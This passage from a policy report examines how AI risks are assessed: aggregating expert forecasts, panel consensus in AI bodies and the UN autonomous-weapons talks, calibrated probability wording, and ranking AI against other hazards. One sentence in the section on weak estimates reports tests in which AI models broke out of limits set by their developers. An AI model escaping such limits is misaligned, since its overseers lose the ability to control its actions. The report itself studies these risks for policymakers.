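The median, the middle answer, is 1 per cent. A third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For 20 per cent, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The geometric mean of the five odds is the fifth root of their product:

(0.0010 × 0.0050 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0146.

Converted back into a probability, this is 0.0146/1.0146, or about 1.4 per cent.

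The methods differ in how they treat extreme answers:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5.3% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Highest is 40% instead of 20% | 9.3% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Lowest is 0.001% instead of 0.1% | 5.3% | 1% | 0.6% |

The mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right, and it reflects a lone expert's warning. But one person's answer accounts for 4 of its 5.3 percentage points, and the mean is almost the same whether the lowest answer is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The median protects against a careless or strategic answer at either end, and in the 2022 tournament medians were clearly more accurate than the typical individual. However, the median is also barely affected by an extreme answer from an expert who knows something the others don't. The geometric mean of odds uses every answer and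 treats the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent much like the step from 1 to 10, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

For rare events, the median or the geometric mean of odds is usually the safer headline figure, with the mean beside it if the ministry wants to calculate expected losses. The choice of summary figure can matter more than the choice of experts. Saeri and colleagues report means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, and with these five answers that difference in method alone would change the result fivefold. An assessor with only five answers should print them all.

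### Signs of a weak estimate

When a question describes an event vaguely, the answers often cluster at both ends of the scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Some respondents may have imagined a program that ignores a stop command for a minute, and others a permanent loss of control. In several tests in July and August 2026, AI models broke out of the limits that developers had set for them, so on the first reading the event had already happened.

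Wording can change answers even when the event is clear. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10 per cent among researchers whose question named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI. The second event is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Definitions may also explain some of the disagreement about AGI. The median practitioner expected "AGI-like" systems in 2032, while the institute's median expert said 2050 when asked in the same months with a stricter definition.

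The choice of panel members can largely determine the result. In an exercise that brought worried and sceptical participants together, the worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. Long discussion hardly changed either group's view. Readers therefore need to know how panel members were recruited and how many people declined. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves and acknowledge that those who did may be more worried than other experts. The survey of practitioners recruited through professional networks and received 111 responses to 350 invitations. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI.

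A decimal point is a common sign of false precision. Saeri and colleagues give 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, with a 95 per cent interval from 15.1 to 27.5. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far all of them might be wrong. Percentages of people need the same care. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues stress that 61 per cent rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 surveyed. Nine of those 34 put the two figures in the same range.

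Reports list the experts' degrees and years of service, so it is easy to overlook that they give no record of past accuracy. An organiser can partly fix this by adding a few questions that will be settled within a year. In spring 2026 the institute's panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a model reached 3.1 hours. The organisers therefore knew within weeks that the panel had again underestimated the pace of progress.

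### Should anyone give numbers for events without precedent?

Critics say that a probability for something that has never happened is only a feeling expressed as a percentage. Weather forecasters can learn from thousands of earlier days, but there is no comparable record for advanced AI. People setting budgets may then give the number more authority than the forecaster claimed for it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives an example of how widely such estimates can differ. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.000000005 per cent to 0.02 per cent, a factor of four million.

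The usual reply is that a government can't avoid the judgement by leaving out the number. If it refuses to pay for a safeguard, it has acted as though the risk were small, and nobody can check its reasoning. A rough estimate may also be enough. Suppose DNA screening costs $20 million a year and would halve the chance of an outbreak that would cost $100 billion. It pays for itself if the yearly chance is above

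$20 million / (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent.

The ministry then only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 0.04 per cent. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, at least half of the forecasters put it above that figure, but at least a quarter put it far below. Despite this disagreement, the forecasts make a reasonable case for screening.

The reply works less well when the experts' answers span a factor of four million, because almost any threshold will then fall between them. The critics are right that an average would mislead in that case, and the assessor should report the range and the reasons for it. Panels do better when they estimate individual steps in a chain of events, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task, because somebody can run the trial and find out who was right.

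## How panels reach agreement and word their conclusions

A survey that asks 40 experts for a probability can publish all 40 answers, but a panel writing a report has to settle on shared wording. How much a sentence in the report counts as evidence depends on how the panel settled on it. A newspaper may write "experts agree" whether 30 people drafted the sentence and others commented on it, or 128 governments decided not to object to it.

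### From appointment to publication

| | Who chooses the members | Who drafts | Who comments | Who can block a sentence | Where dissent appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair; governments and organisations nominate advisers | Independent writing team | Advisers, senior researchers, companies, civil society | The chair and writers | In the text, as scientific disagreement |
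| UN Scientific Panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel | No government has to approve the text | No single member | In the text, and in a general disclaimer |
| Global Commission | The commission's organisers | Chair and commissioners | Expert Advisory Group | Chair and commissioners | In a disclaimer on behalf of the advisers |
| GGE | Each state sends its own delegates | The chair proposes, states amend | States and observers | Any state | In statements for the record |

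The International AI Safety Report gives its writers the most freedom. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the 2026 edition and used reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. It makes sense to consult these companies because they know things about their models that nobody else does, but readers can't see what changes they asked for. AI panels could follow the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, which publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

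Governments only advise on the report, so a government that doesn't take part cannot stop it. The 2026 edition lists 32 countries and organisations that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The report describes itself as the work of over 100 experts, but according to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any particular writer or adviser, or even those of Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it. A minister can therefore cite the report for a finding, but not as proof that 100 experts believe it.

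The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect members to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement"; by "unilateral" they presumably meant "unanimous". This rule lets 40 people publish without giving each a veto, but a reader cannot tell whether one member or 12 rejected a particular finding. The panel could fix this by printing the number of members who dissented next to each disputed sentence.

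The Global Commission's chair and 17 commissioners take sole responsibility for their text. Members of its advisory group wrote policy notes that informed the report, but GC REAIM states that the report does not necessarily reflect their views. The commission also makes recommendations, which require agreement about what should be done as well as about the facts. A reader can accept the commission's evidence and reject its advice, just as two engineers may agree that a targeting program fails in fog but disagree about whether to ban it.

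At the IPCC, scientists write the long chapters and governments then approve the short summary line by line, a procedure that neither of the AI panels uses. Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to disown the summary afterwards, but the session takes days and can soften the wording.

### What consensus means among states

In disarmament talks, consensus means that no state formally objects. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) distinguishes this from unanimity, because a state can join a consensus while disagreeing with parts of the text. It also reports that some groups of governmental experts have failed to agree on a report because a single expert objected.

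Suppose each of the CCW's 128 parties had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. The sentence would survive with a probability of

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28, or 28 per cent.

Under majority voting it would almost certainly pass. Real states don't object independently, because allies coordinate and few governments like to be the only one objecting. But the calculation still shows why a text that needs everyone's consent tends to keep its general principles and lose its details.

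A state that objects to part of a text can also allow its adoption and record the disagreement. In July 2025 a UN working group on cybersecurity adopted its final report by consensus, but the United States dissociated itself from four passages over references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. An assessor can use this kind of dissent to see exactly which paragraphs a state disputes.

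Votes give even more detail, because anyone can look up which governments opposed which paragraph. In late 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted and held 160 votes on individual paragraphs. A consensus text has no voting record, so the assessor has to work out who objected to what from drafts and speeches.

Mexico has argued that consensus has become a veto that serves a few states. Defenders of consensus usually argue that rules about weapons matter little if the countries with the most weapons reject them. The GGE's work in 2026 offers evidence for both sides.

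### What the GGE gained and lost in September 2026

According to United Nations (2025), the group's mandate was to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument, without deciding beforehand what kind it would be. States that wanted a treaty and states that wanted guidelines could both work on that basis.

The chair's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), carried a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Under that rule, delegations reopened paragraphs in September that they had accepted in spring. The chair circulated a first version of the final report on 7 July, and in August the ICRC thought that it captured much of the substance of three years of discussion. On 4 September, the last day, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that agreement was uncertain.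 That afternoon the chair suspended the meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and called the delegates back for 7.30 pm. They adopted the report that night.

The final text recognises the need for human control and judgement but omits several safeguards that were in earlier versions. According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week, Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had referred to the reliability and predictability of the weapons and to traceability in their use. Ireland's delegate regretted the absence of legal reviews of systems after modification. Norway's delegate regretted the absence of a requirement that a person authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

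One explanation for the omissions is the last-minute changes that Austria complained about. Norway said some measures had not matured in time, and the American delegate said the group had needed longer to agree on when to review modified systems. All of them may be right about different paragraphs. The final report does not show which explanation is correct, so an assessor should compare it with the earlier drafts. If a safeguard appears in every draft except the last, it was more likely removed through bargaining than because of new evidence.

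The consensus rule also gave other governments a description of autonomous weapons that they can quote to both the United States and Russia, which a majority vote could not have done. The American delegate praised the agreed description as a result that had "long eluded" the group, and Russia's delegate welcomed the report. Ebo and Prizeman note that diplomats often reuse wording from consensus texts without renegotiating it, and are less likely to treat wording that passed by a vote as agreed. Even so, some states later contest language they once accepted.

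A reader who looks only at the adopted text would miss Türkiye's reservations. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that several paragraphs with the word "must" reflect only the duties each state already has, and that accepting them did not make them settled law for everybody. The delegate asked for the statement to go on record. A lawyer who quotes one of those paragraphs as a new obligation would be claiming more than Türkiye agreed to.

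### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE had asked the review conference to endorse the elements and to decide, again by consensus, what the group should do next. The positions before the meeting were far apart:

- The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, because in its view existing law already governs warfare.
- Russia had not announced a position for the conference, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), but had resisted binding rules before. Israel opposed them too.
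- Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press.
- Britain, France and Germany proposed to negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it would bind, as a Human Rights Watch campaigner told Reuters.
- The ICRC, which takes part as an observer and cannot block anything, wanted states to draft a binding treaty within a year.

The chair of the talks suggested allowing two years to negotiate a binding protocol, but the delegates did not get to discuss weapons on the first day. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda because it wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported this demand, but Russia's objection was enough to adjourn the meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) describes similar disputes at earlier meetings, where some states refused to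 confirm the rules of procedure, and suggests that this is why hardly anyone wanted to preside over the 2026 conference.

KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that delegates emerged at 4.30 on Saturday morning with a compromise that gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) until 2028. The timetable came from the chair's proposal, and the legal status was left open, similar to the British, French and German proposal. The United States did not get the five years it wanted, but it can still insist on guidelines in 2028 because the group will again need everyone's consent.

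Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that a binding treaty is still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not ordered immediate negotiations on one. Anews also reports that procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules, a setback that has drawn less notice.

The counts of supporters refer to different things. The 100 or so countries wanted binding rules within a short time. In September, 47 states had signed a joint call to negotiate an instrument, and the African parties had made a similar call. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October, but some of them don't belong to the CCW. The first figure is the most suitable evidence of support for a binding treaty.

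States that want to avoid the veto could move the talks elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues point to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, and to the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which states negotiated outside the UN. At the September meeting, Singapore's delegate argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that develop and operate such weapons. The evidence from the mine ban is mixed. The United States never joined, yet for years it restricted its own use of such mines. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

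### Words for probability

Vague words help panels agree. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although all had approved the sentence.

Calibrated language is meant to prevent this by giving each word a fixed meaning. IPCC reports rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts or studies as low, medium or high. Confidence in the finding is based on these two ratings and has five levels, from very low to very high. A separate scale covers likelihood, the probability that something happens or is true.

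Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. Someone who finds a bent coin in the street might also say 50 per cent, but with very low confidence. American intelligence analysts also use both scales, and their rules forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

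The same word can stand for different ranges in different organisations:

| Probability | IPCC | US intelligence | British intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Unlikely (0–33%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Highly unlikely (10–20%) |
| 42% | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Unlikely (20–45%) | Realistic possibility (40–50%) |
| 60% | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Likely (55–80%) | Likely or probable (55–75%) |
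| 92% | Very likely (90–100%) | Very likely (80–95%) | No term, because the scale has gaps |

Scientists and a defence ministry's intelligence service could both give an event a 42 per cent chance, but the scientists' report could call it "about as likely as not" and the intelligence report "unlikely". A ministry that receives both reports could wrongly conclude that they disagree.

A panel should print the numbers beside terms such as "very likely" every time it uses them, because a table of definitions at the front of the report is not enough. In an experiment published in 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the intended probabilities. People often placed "very likely" well below 90 per cent. Their estimates improved when the sentences included the numbers beside the words.

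### One sentence, rewritten

Bengio and colleagues write that companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests "could not rule out the possibility" that new models would "meaningfully help novices" develop biological weapons. The sentence is accurate, but "could not rule out" could describe a probability of 1 per cent or 60 per cent, and readers may disagree about how much help is meaningful.

To replace these words, a writer needs a specific claim and a study that bears on it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came too late for that report but can serve here, with its best estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.62). If the uncertainty has roughly the shape of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is

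(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / 3.92 ≈ 0.32.

A doubling then lies (ln 2 − ln 1.4) / 0.32 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations above the best estimate, and the chance that the true effect is at least that large is about 13 per cent. In the IPCC's terms, the sentence might become:

*It is unlikely (0–33 per cent) that mid-2025 AI models at least double a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task in making a virus (limited evidence, medium agreement).*

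The new sentence specifies the models, the people, the task and the size of the effect. A critic can now object that 13 per cent is too low, or test the figure in a larger trial. Readers can also tell from the words in brackets that the estimate rests mostly on one study.

But the original sentence was about developing a weapon, while the rewritten one covers a single laboratory task and omits planning, materials and everything that happens after the laboratory work. It also leaves out the companies and the fact that they acted without proof. "Unlikely" may also reassure a minister who would never accept a 13 per cent chance of doubling a terrorist's prospects. The best solution is to print both sentences, presenting the companies' decision as a fact about policy and the probability as a finding about the models.

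Some sentences can't be rewritten because they make no definite claim. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, which almost nothing could prove wrong. This fairly describes how little anyone knew, but a ministry cannot plan with it. The forecasts and scenarios the report added in 2026 are more useful. The UN panel's warning that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" has a similar weakness, since "may" sets no lower limit on the probability. A reviewer can catch such sentences by asking the writer what would have to happen for them to be false.

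Calibrated words also make it harder for the panel to agree. Forty people who would all accept "may" might not all accept "unlikely (0–33 per cent)", and the discussion could take a week. If they cannot agree on a range, the report can give the range that most of them accept and state how many prefer another.

### When the evidence stops

Writers have to stop adding evidence before publication so that others can check and translate the text. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 includes evidence up to December 2025. Two months is a short gap for a document of its size, and many reports take longer. But people keep quoting a yearly report until the next edition appears, and by then even its newest evidence is more than a year old.

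According to the February edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, a model had reached 3.1 hours with 80 per cent reliability. That is about six times as long, but the comparison is rough because the report's list of key developments gives no percentage for "reliably".

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of such programming tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of 3.3 to 8 (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8). A reader can use this rate to judge how outdated a figure is, but not to estimate progress in other subjects, because progress in programming is weak evidence of whether a drone can recognise a surrendering soldier.

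One report can have several cut-off dates. The World Internet Conference closed its assessment of 24 countries on 31 August 2026 and published it in November, but its chapter on AI capabilities cites a source the writers consulted on 21 October. The report would therefore omit a law passed in September, even though it includes newer information about models.

Some findings go out of date faster than others. A 1999 experiment on how people trust automated advice is still worth reading, whereas a test score from the previous spring may be for a model that nobody uses any more. Panels could date each important finding and name an event that should prompt a review, such as a new model passing a particular test. The UN panel has promised updates during the year and short briefs on new developments, which should help if readers notice them. Until then, an assessor can treat an old capability score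 as a minimum, but needs to check an old statement that AI cannot do something before repeating it.

### The same people on several panels

The two scientific panels have three people in common, including Bengio, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The published lists of names show overlap with other bodies too.

| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN Scientific Panel | Global Commission |
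|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Scientific Panel** | Yoshua Bengio, Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf | | |
| **Global Commission** | Stuart Russell | Balaraman Ravindran | |
| **World Internet Conference** | Malcolm Murray, Ya-Qin Zhang, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | None | Yi Zeng, Jimena Viveros |

Five of the six pairs share at least one person, even without counting the government nominees who advised Bengio's team. The roles of these shared people differ a lot. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is a member of the Global Commission and a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the World Internet Conference report with Zeng but only informally reviewed the International AI Safety Report, and may have read no more than a chapter of it.

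It isn't improper for panels to share members, since few people know both the technology and the policy. A member who sits on two panels can bring corrections from one to the other, but can also bring errors and habits of thought. Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel both use "evidence dilemma" in their summaries for the problem that governments must decide before good evidence exists. The idea is sensible, but finding it in both reports doesn't mean that the two groups arrived at it separately.

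Panel members may also have produced some of the evidence. GC REAIM's commissioners include Kenneth Payne, who ran the simulated nuclear crises, and Michael Horowitz, who tested automation bias with pictures of aircraft. If the commission cites their work, its opinion of that work is not independent.

Suppose three reports each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong on some point. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008, or less than 1 per cent. If all three took the point from the same study, they are right or wrong together, so the chance is still 20 per cent. Real panels fall in between, because they read many of the same studies but don't always judge them alike.

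An assessor can learn more about how much panels' agreement adds by comparing their reference lists than by comparing their members' names. Three panels with no members in common may all rely on the same laboratory trial with 153 volunteers, which is only one piece of evidence. Agreement between two panels with the same chair does add something if they rely on different kinds of data, such as a trial in one report and police records in the other.

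## Ranking AI risks against other hazards

A government that accepts an assessment of AI's risks still has to decide how much to spend on them compared with floods, epidemics and power cuts. These hazards have no common unit, so any ranking depends on what its makers chose to compare. In a survey from January 2026, AI ranked thirtieth or fifth among the same 33 risks, depending on how far ahead respondents looked. Other comparisons don't rank AI, and they differ on whether its military uses belong under AI or war.

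### Likelihood and impact on a grid

National risk registers usually plot each emergency on a grid of likelihood against impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, covers 95 risks. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its likelihood from 1 (under 0.2 per cent) to 5 (over 25 per cent) and its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the results. According to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), the most severe risks were a pandemic and a failure of the water supply, with high likelihood and potentially catastrophic impact.

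AI does not appear on the grid, which the UK government reserves for acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, describes 26 chronic risks without scoring their probability, because the government found that traditional scoring works less well for lasting, systemic problems. The entry on AI links it to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It says little about armed forces beyond noting that the pursuit of economic and military advantage may lead to an AI arms race.

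Military AI has no score of its own in Britain's public risk register. The register includes attacks on Britain and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, so officials may have counted some of the harm from military AI under those entries. They also keep some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version, and outsiders can't tell whether military AI is among them. The UK government's earlier assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, explicitly excluded military risks.

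In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include a loss of control over AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that AI was listed as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department kept a separate AI risk register. But AI can cause sudden emergencies as well as slow ones. The government added "digital resilience failure" to the grid after a faulty update brought down computers around the world in July 2024. It could add an AI accident too, without waiting for one to happen.

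The grid also hides differences in time frame. Officials judge malicious risks over two years, because such threats change quickly, and all others over five. Suppose a cyberattack and a flood each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year:

- cyberattack over two years: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0 per cent, which scores 3
- flood over five years: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 per cent, which scores 4

The flood looks more likely, although its yearly chance is the same. Comparisons of deliberate AI misuse with natural hazards on this grid need to correct for that.

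Extreme risks pose a different problem because the lowest likelihood band has no lower limit. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance gets the same likelihood score as one with a 1 in 10 million chance. Two risks with the same impact score may also differ greatly in how many people they would kill, because that score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and the international order.

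### Expected losses and worst cases

Multiplying likelihood by severity avoids the bands but requires a number for each. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research institute RAND, had this difficulty in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which compares six hazards for the US government: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. A 2022 law had called for an assessment of the next 30 years.

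Geologists put the yearly probability of a supervolcano eruption, the largest kind, at 0.000067, or about once in 15,000 years, which comes to 0.2 per cent over 30 years. Estimates for a nuclear war this century ran from negligible to over 80 per cent. For AI, Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. Sorting the six hazards by their published probabilities would produce a list of volcanoes and asteroids, because their craters can be counted.

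Willis and colleagues therefore charted the hazards by how far their consequences would reach and how good the evidence is, rather than ranking them by expected loss. The chart shows "AI's effects on existing risks" separately from unaligned artificial general intelligence, whose goals would conflict with people's. Their summary has no entry for military AI, but some of the harm from military uses would fall under nuclear war, a risk they say AI amplifies.

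The assessment predates the laboratory trials and most of the crisis simulations of 2025 and 2026, so its account of the evidence on AI is now mainly of historical interest. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers the same six hazards, but it measures public opinion, so it does not update the assessment.

Another approach compares hazards only by their worst possible outcomes. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. The review *Extinction of the human species* also notes that only some global catastrophes would lead to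 extinction. Because Ord's ranking leaves out smaller wars and mistaken air strikes, it is a poor guide for a defence ministry that also wants to prevent them.

A ranking also depends on which hazards are compared. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* concludes that AI most likely poses the highest catastrophic risk, but it compares AI only with solar flares, supervolcanoes and pandemics, not with nuclear war.

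### Rankings by opinion

In August and September 2025, 1,105 people from business, universities, governments and other organisations rated the severity of global risks for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. They rated each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" averaged 3.50 over two years, ranking 30th of 33. Over ten years it averaged 5.28 and ranked fifth, the largest rise of any risk.

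The same survey also ranked AI eighth on a separate question, which asked 1,302 people to name the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI was chosen by 4 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for armed conflict between or within states. A risk can rank high on such a question if a small group is very worried about it, even if most people rate it low.

Respondents had to decide where military AI belonged. The AI risk covers harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies from advances in AI, while armed conflict, cyber insecurity, and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are separate entries. Someone worried about autonomous drones might have raised the score for AI, for armed conflict, for both or for neither. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that AI's low two-year rank could mean either that people see AI risks as distant or that they see them as part of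 other risks, such as armed conflict. These explanations have very different implications for a defence budget. The report's chapter on AI includes military mistakes, such as an early-warning system misreading a missile test.

Ranks are also hard to compare across years because the list changes. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), "adverse tech advances" ranked eighth on the ten-year list in 2022. AI now has its own entry, and quantum computing and biotechnology share another, so AI's fifth place does not show that concern about technology rose by three places.

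The results also depend on who answers. About 56 per cent of respondents to the main survey lived in Europe or North America and 5 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa. AI ranked 30th in that survey, but in a separate survey of more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, it was the top national risk for the next two years in three countries and among the top five in 20. The main survey's ranking would be a poor basis for policy in those countries.

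The Doomsday Clock rests on the opinions of a much smaller group. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the setting on 27 January, four seconds closer to midnight than the year before and the closest ever. A board of specialists chooses the time after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The time combines nuclear weapons, climate change, biology, AI and other technologies, and nobody outside the board can tell how many of the four seconds are due to AI. A second doesn't correspond to a number of deaths or a probability, so although the clock may attract attention, a finance ministry can't use it to divide a budget.

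The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' explanations of its Doomsday Clock are more useful than the time the clock shows. *Disruptive technologies* (2026) counts military AI as a disruptive technology and singles out the use of AI in nuclear command. It also discusses AI-designed pathogens, which the main statement includes among the biological threats. A risk register that added up both entries would count the same deaths twice, though the repetition does no harm in an essay.

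### Priority by urgency and reversibility

The World Internet Conference compares AI risks only with each other, leaving out natural hazards such as floods and volcanoes, and also the military. It sorts the risks into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structures, and catastrophic and existential risks. The first three have already caused considerable harm. Effects in the fourth, which includes jobs and education, build up slowly. Evidence for the fifth comes mainly from tests of models and expert judgement.

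The report sets priorities for particular situations according to their urgency and possible consequences, rather than ranking these areas from one to five. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time is left to intervene. The consequences are assessed by their reach, duration and reversibility. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the report.

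| | Consequences localised and easy to correct | Consequences widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly: a wave of calls with cloned voices | Test and add safeguards before release: a model that might help design a pathogen |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely: an office assistant that misfiles letters | Monitor and adjust: software that gradually replaces trainee jobs |

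Unlike a list of expected deaths, this scheme sets out what an official should do first. Its main weakness is that it ignores how probable a catastrophe is, so an outcome with a 10 per cent chance could end up in the same box as one with a 1 in a million chance. It also sets no numerical thresholds, so two assessors could both follow the rules and place the same model in different boxes.

Current harm is difficult to measure too. The World Internet Conference cites a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. The conference warns that changes in news coverage and in how the monitor collects reports can affect these totals. A topic that journalists cover heavily could therefore look more urgent than it is.

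The scheme would need adjusting for war. A mistaken strike on one house is localised, but it is irreversible for the family inside. An assessor applying the scheme to targeting software would have to decide whether to judge reversibility for society or for the victims.

| Comparison | Who judged | Scale | Place of AI | Place of military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2026 | Officials, with expert challenge | 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact | Outside the grid, as a chronic risk | No entry; perhaps partly under attacks and conflict |
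| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | RAND researchers | Descriptions, with probabilities where possible | One of six hazards, unranked | No entry; partly under nuclear war |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | 1,105 survey respondents | Severity from 1 to 7 | 30th over two years, 5th over ten | Under AI in the text; each respondent's choice in the survey |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026 | A board of specialists | Seconds to midnight | Part of one overall figure | Under disruptive technologies |
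| World Internet Conference, 2026 | Writing group, with outside experts | Urgency and consequences, without numbers | Five areas, AI only | Nowhere |

### A hypothetical example with three hazards

The following numbers are invented. A country faces heatwaves, epidemics and a nuclear strike that another state launches because AI in its warning system raised a false alarm.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Typical deaths | Worst-case deaths |
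|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | 50% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Epidemic | 1% | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Nuclear strike after a false AI warning | 0.01% | 2 million | 100 million |

Expected deaths here use the typical toll, so the epidemic's are 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 a year. The order changes with the method:

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | Epidemic (1,000) | Heatwave (500) | Nuclear strike (200) |
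| Worst case | Nuclear strike (100 million) | Epidemic (2 million) | Heatwave (10,000) |
| Chance of happening within two years | Heatwave (75%) | Epidemic (2%) | Nuclear strike (0.02%) |
| Expected deaths, if the nuclear probability is ten times higher | Nuclear strike (2,000) | Epidemic (1,000) | Heatwave (500) |
| Expected deaths, if the epidemic probability is ten times lower | Heatwave (500) | Nuclear strike (200) | Epidemic (100) |

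Each hazard comes first in at least one ranking, and people can choose different priorities without miscalculating. A minister who expects to leave office in two years has a reason to prepare for heatwaves, while a civil defence planner might start with the worst case.

Correcting a tenfold underestimate of the nuclear strike's likelihood would move it from last place to first, and experts on rare catastrophes often differ by much more than a factor of ten. On the British grid, the same correction would only raise the strike's likelihood score from 1 to 2, since its chance over five years would go from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. Because the grid is less sensitive, small errors affect its rankings less, but it can also hide large errors.

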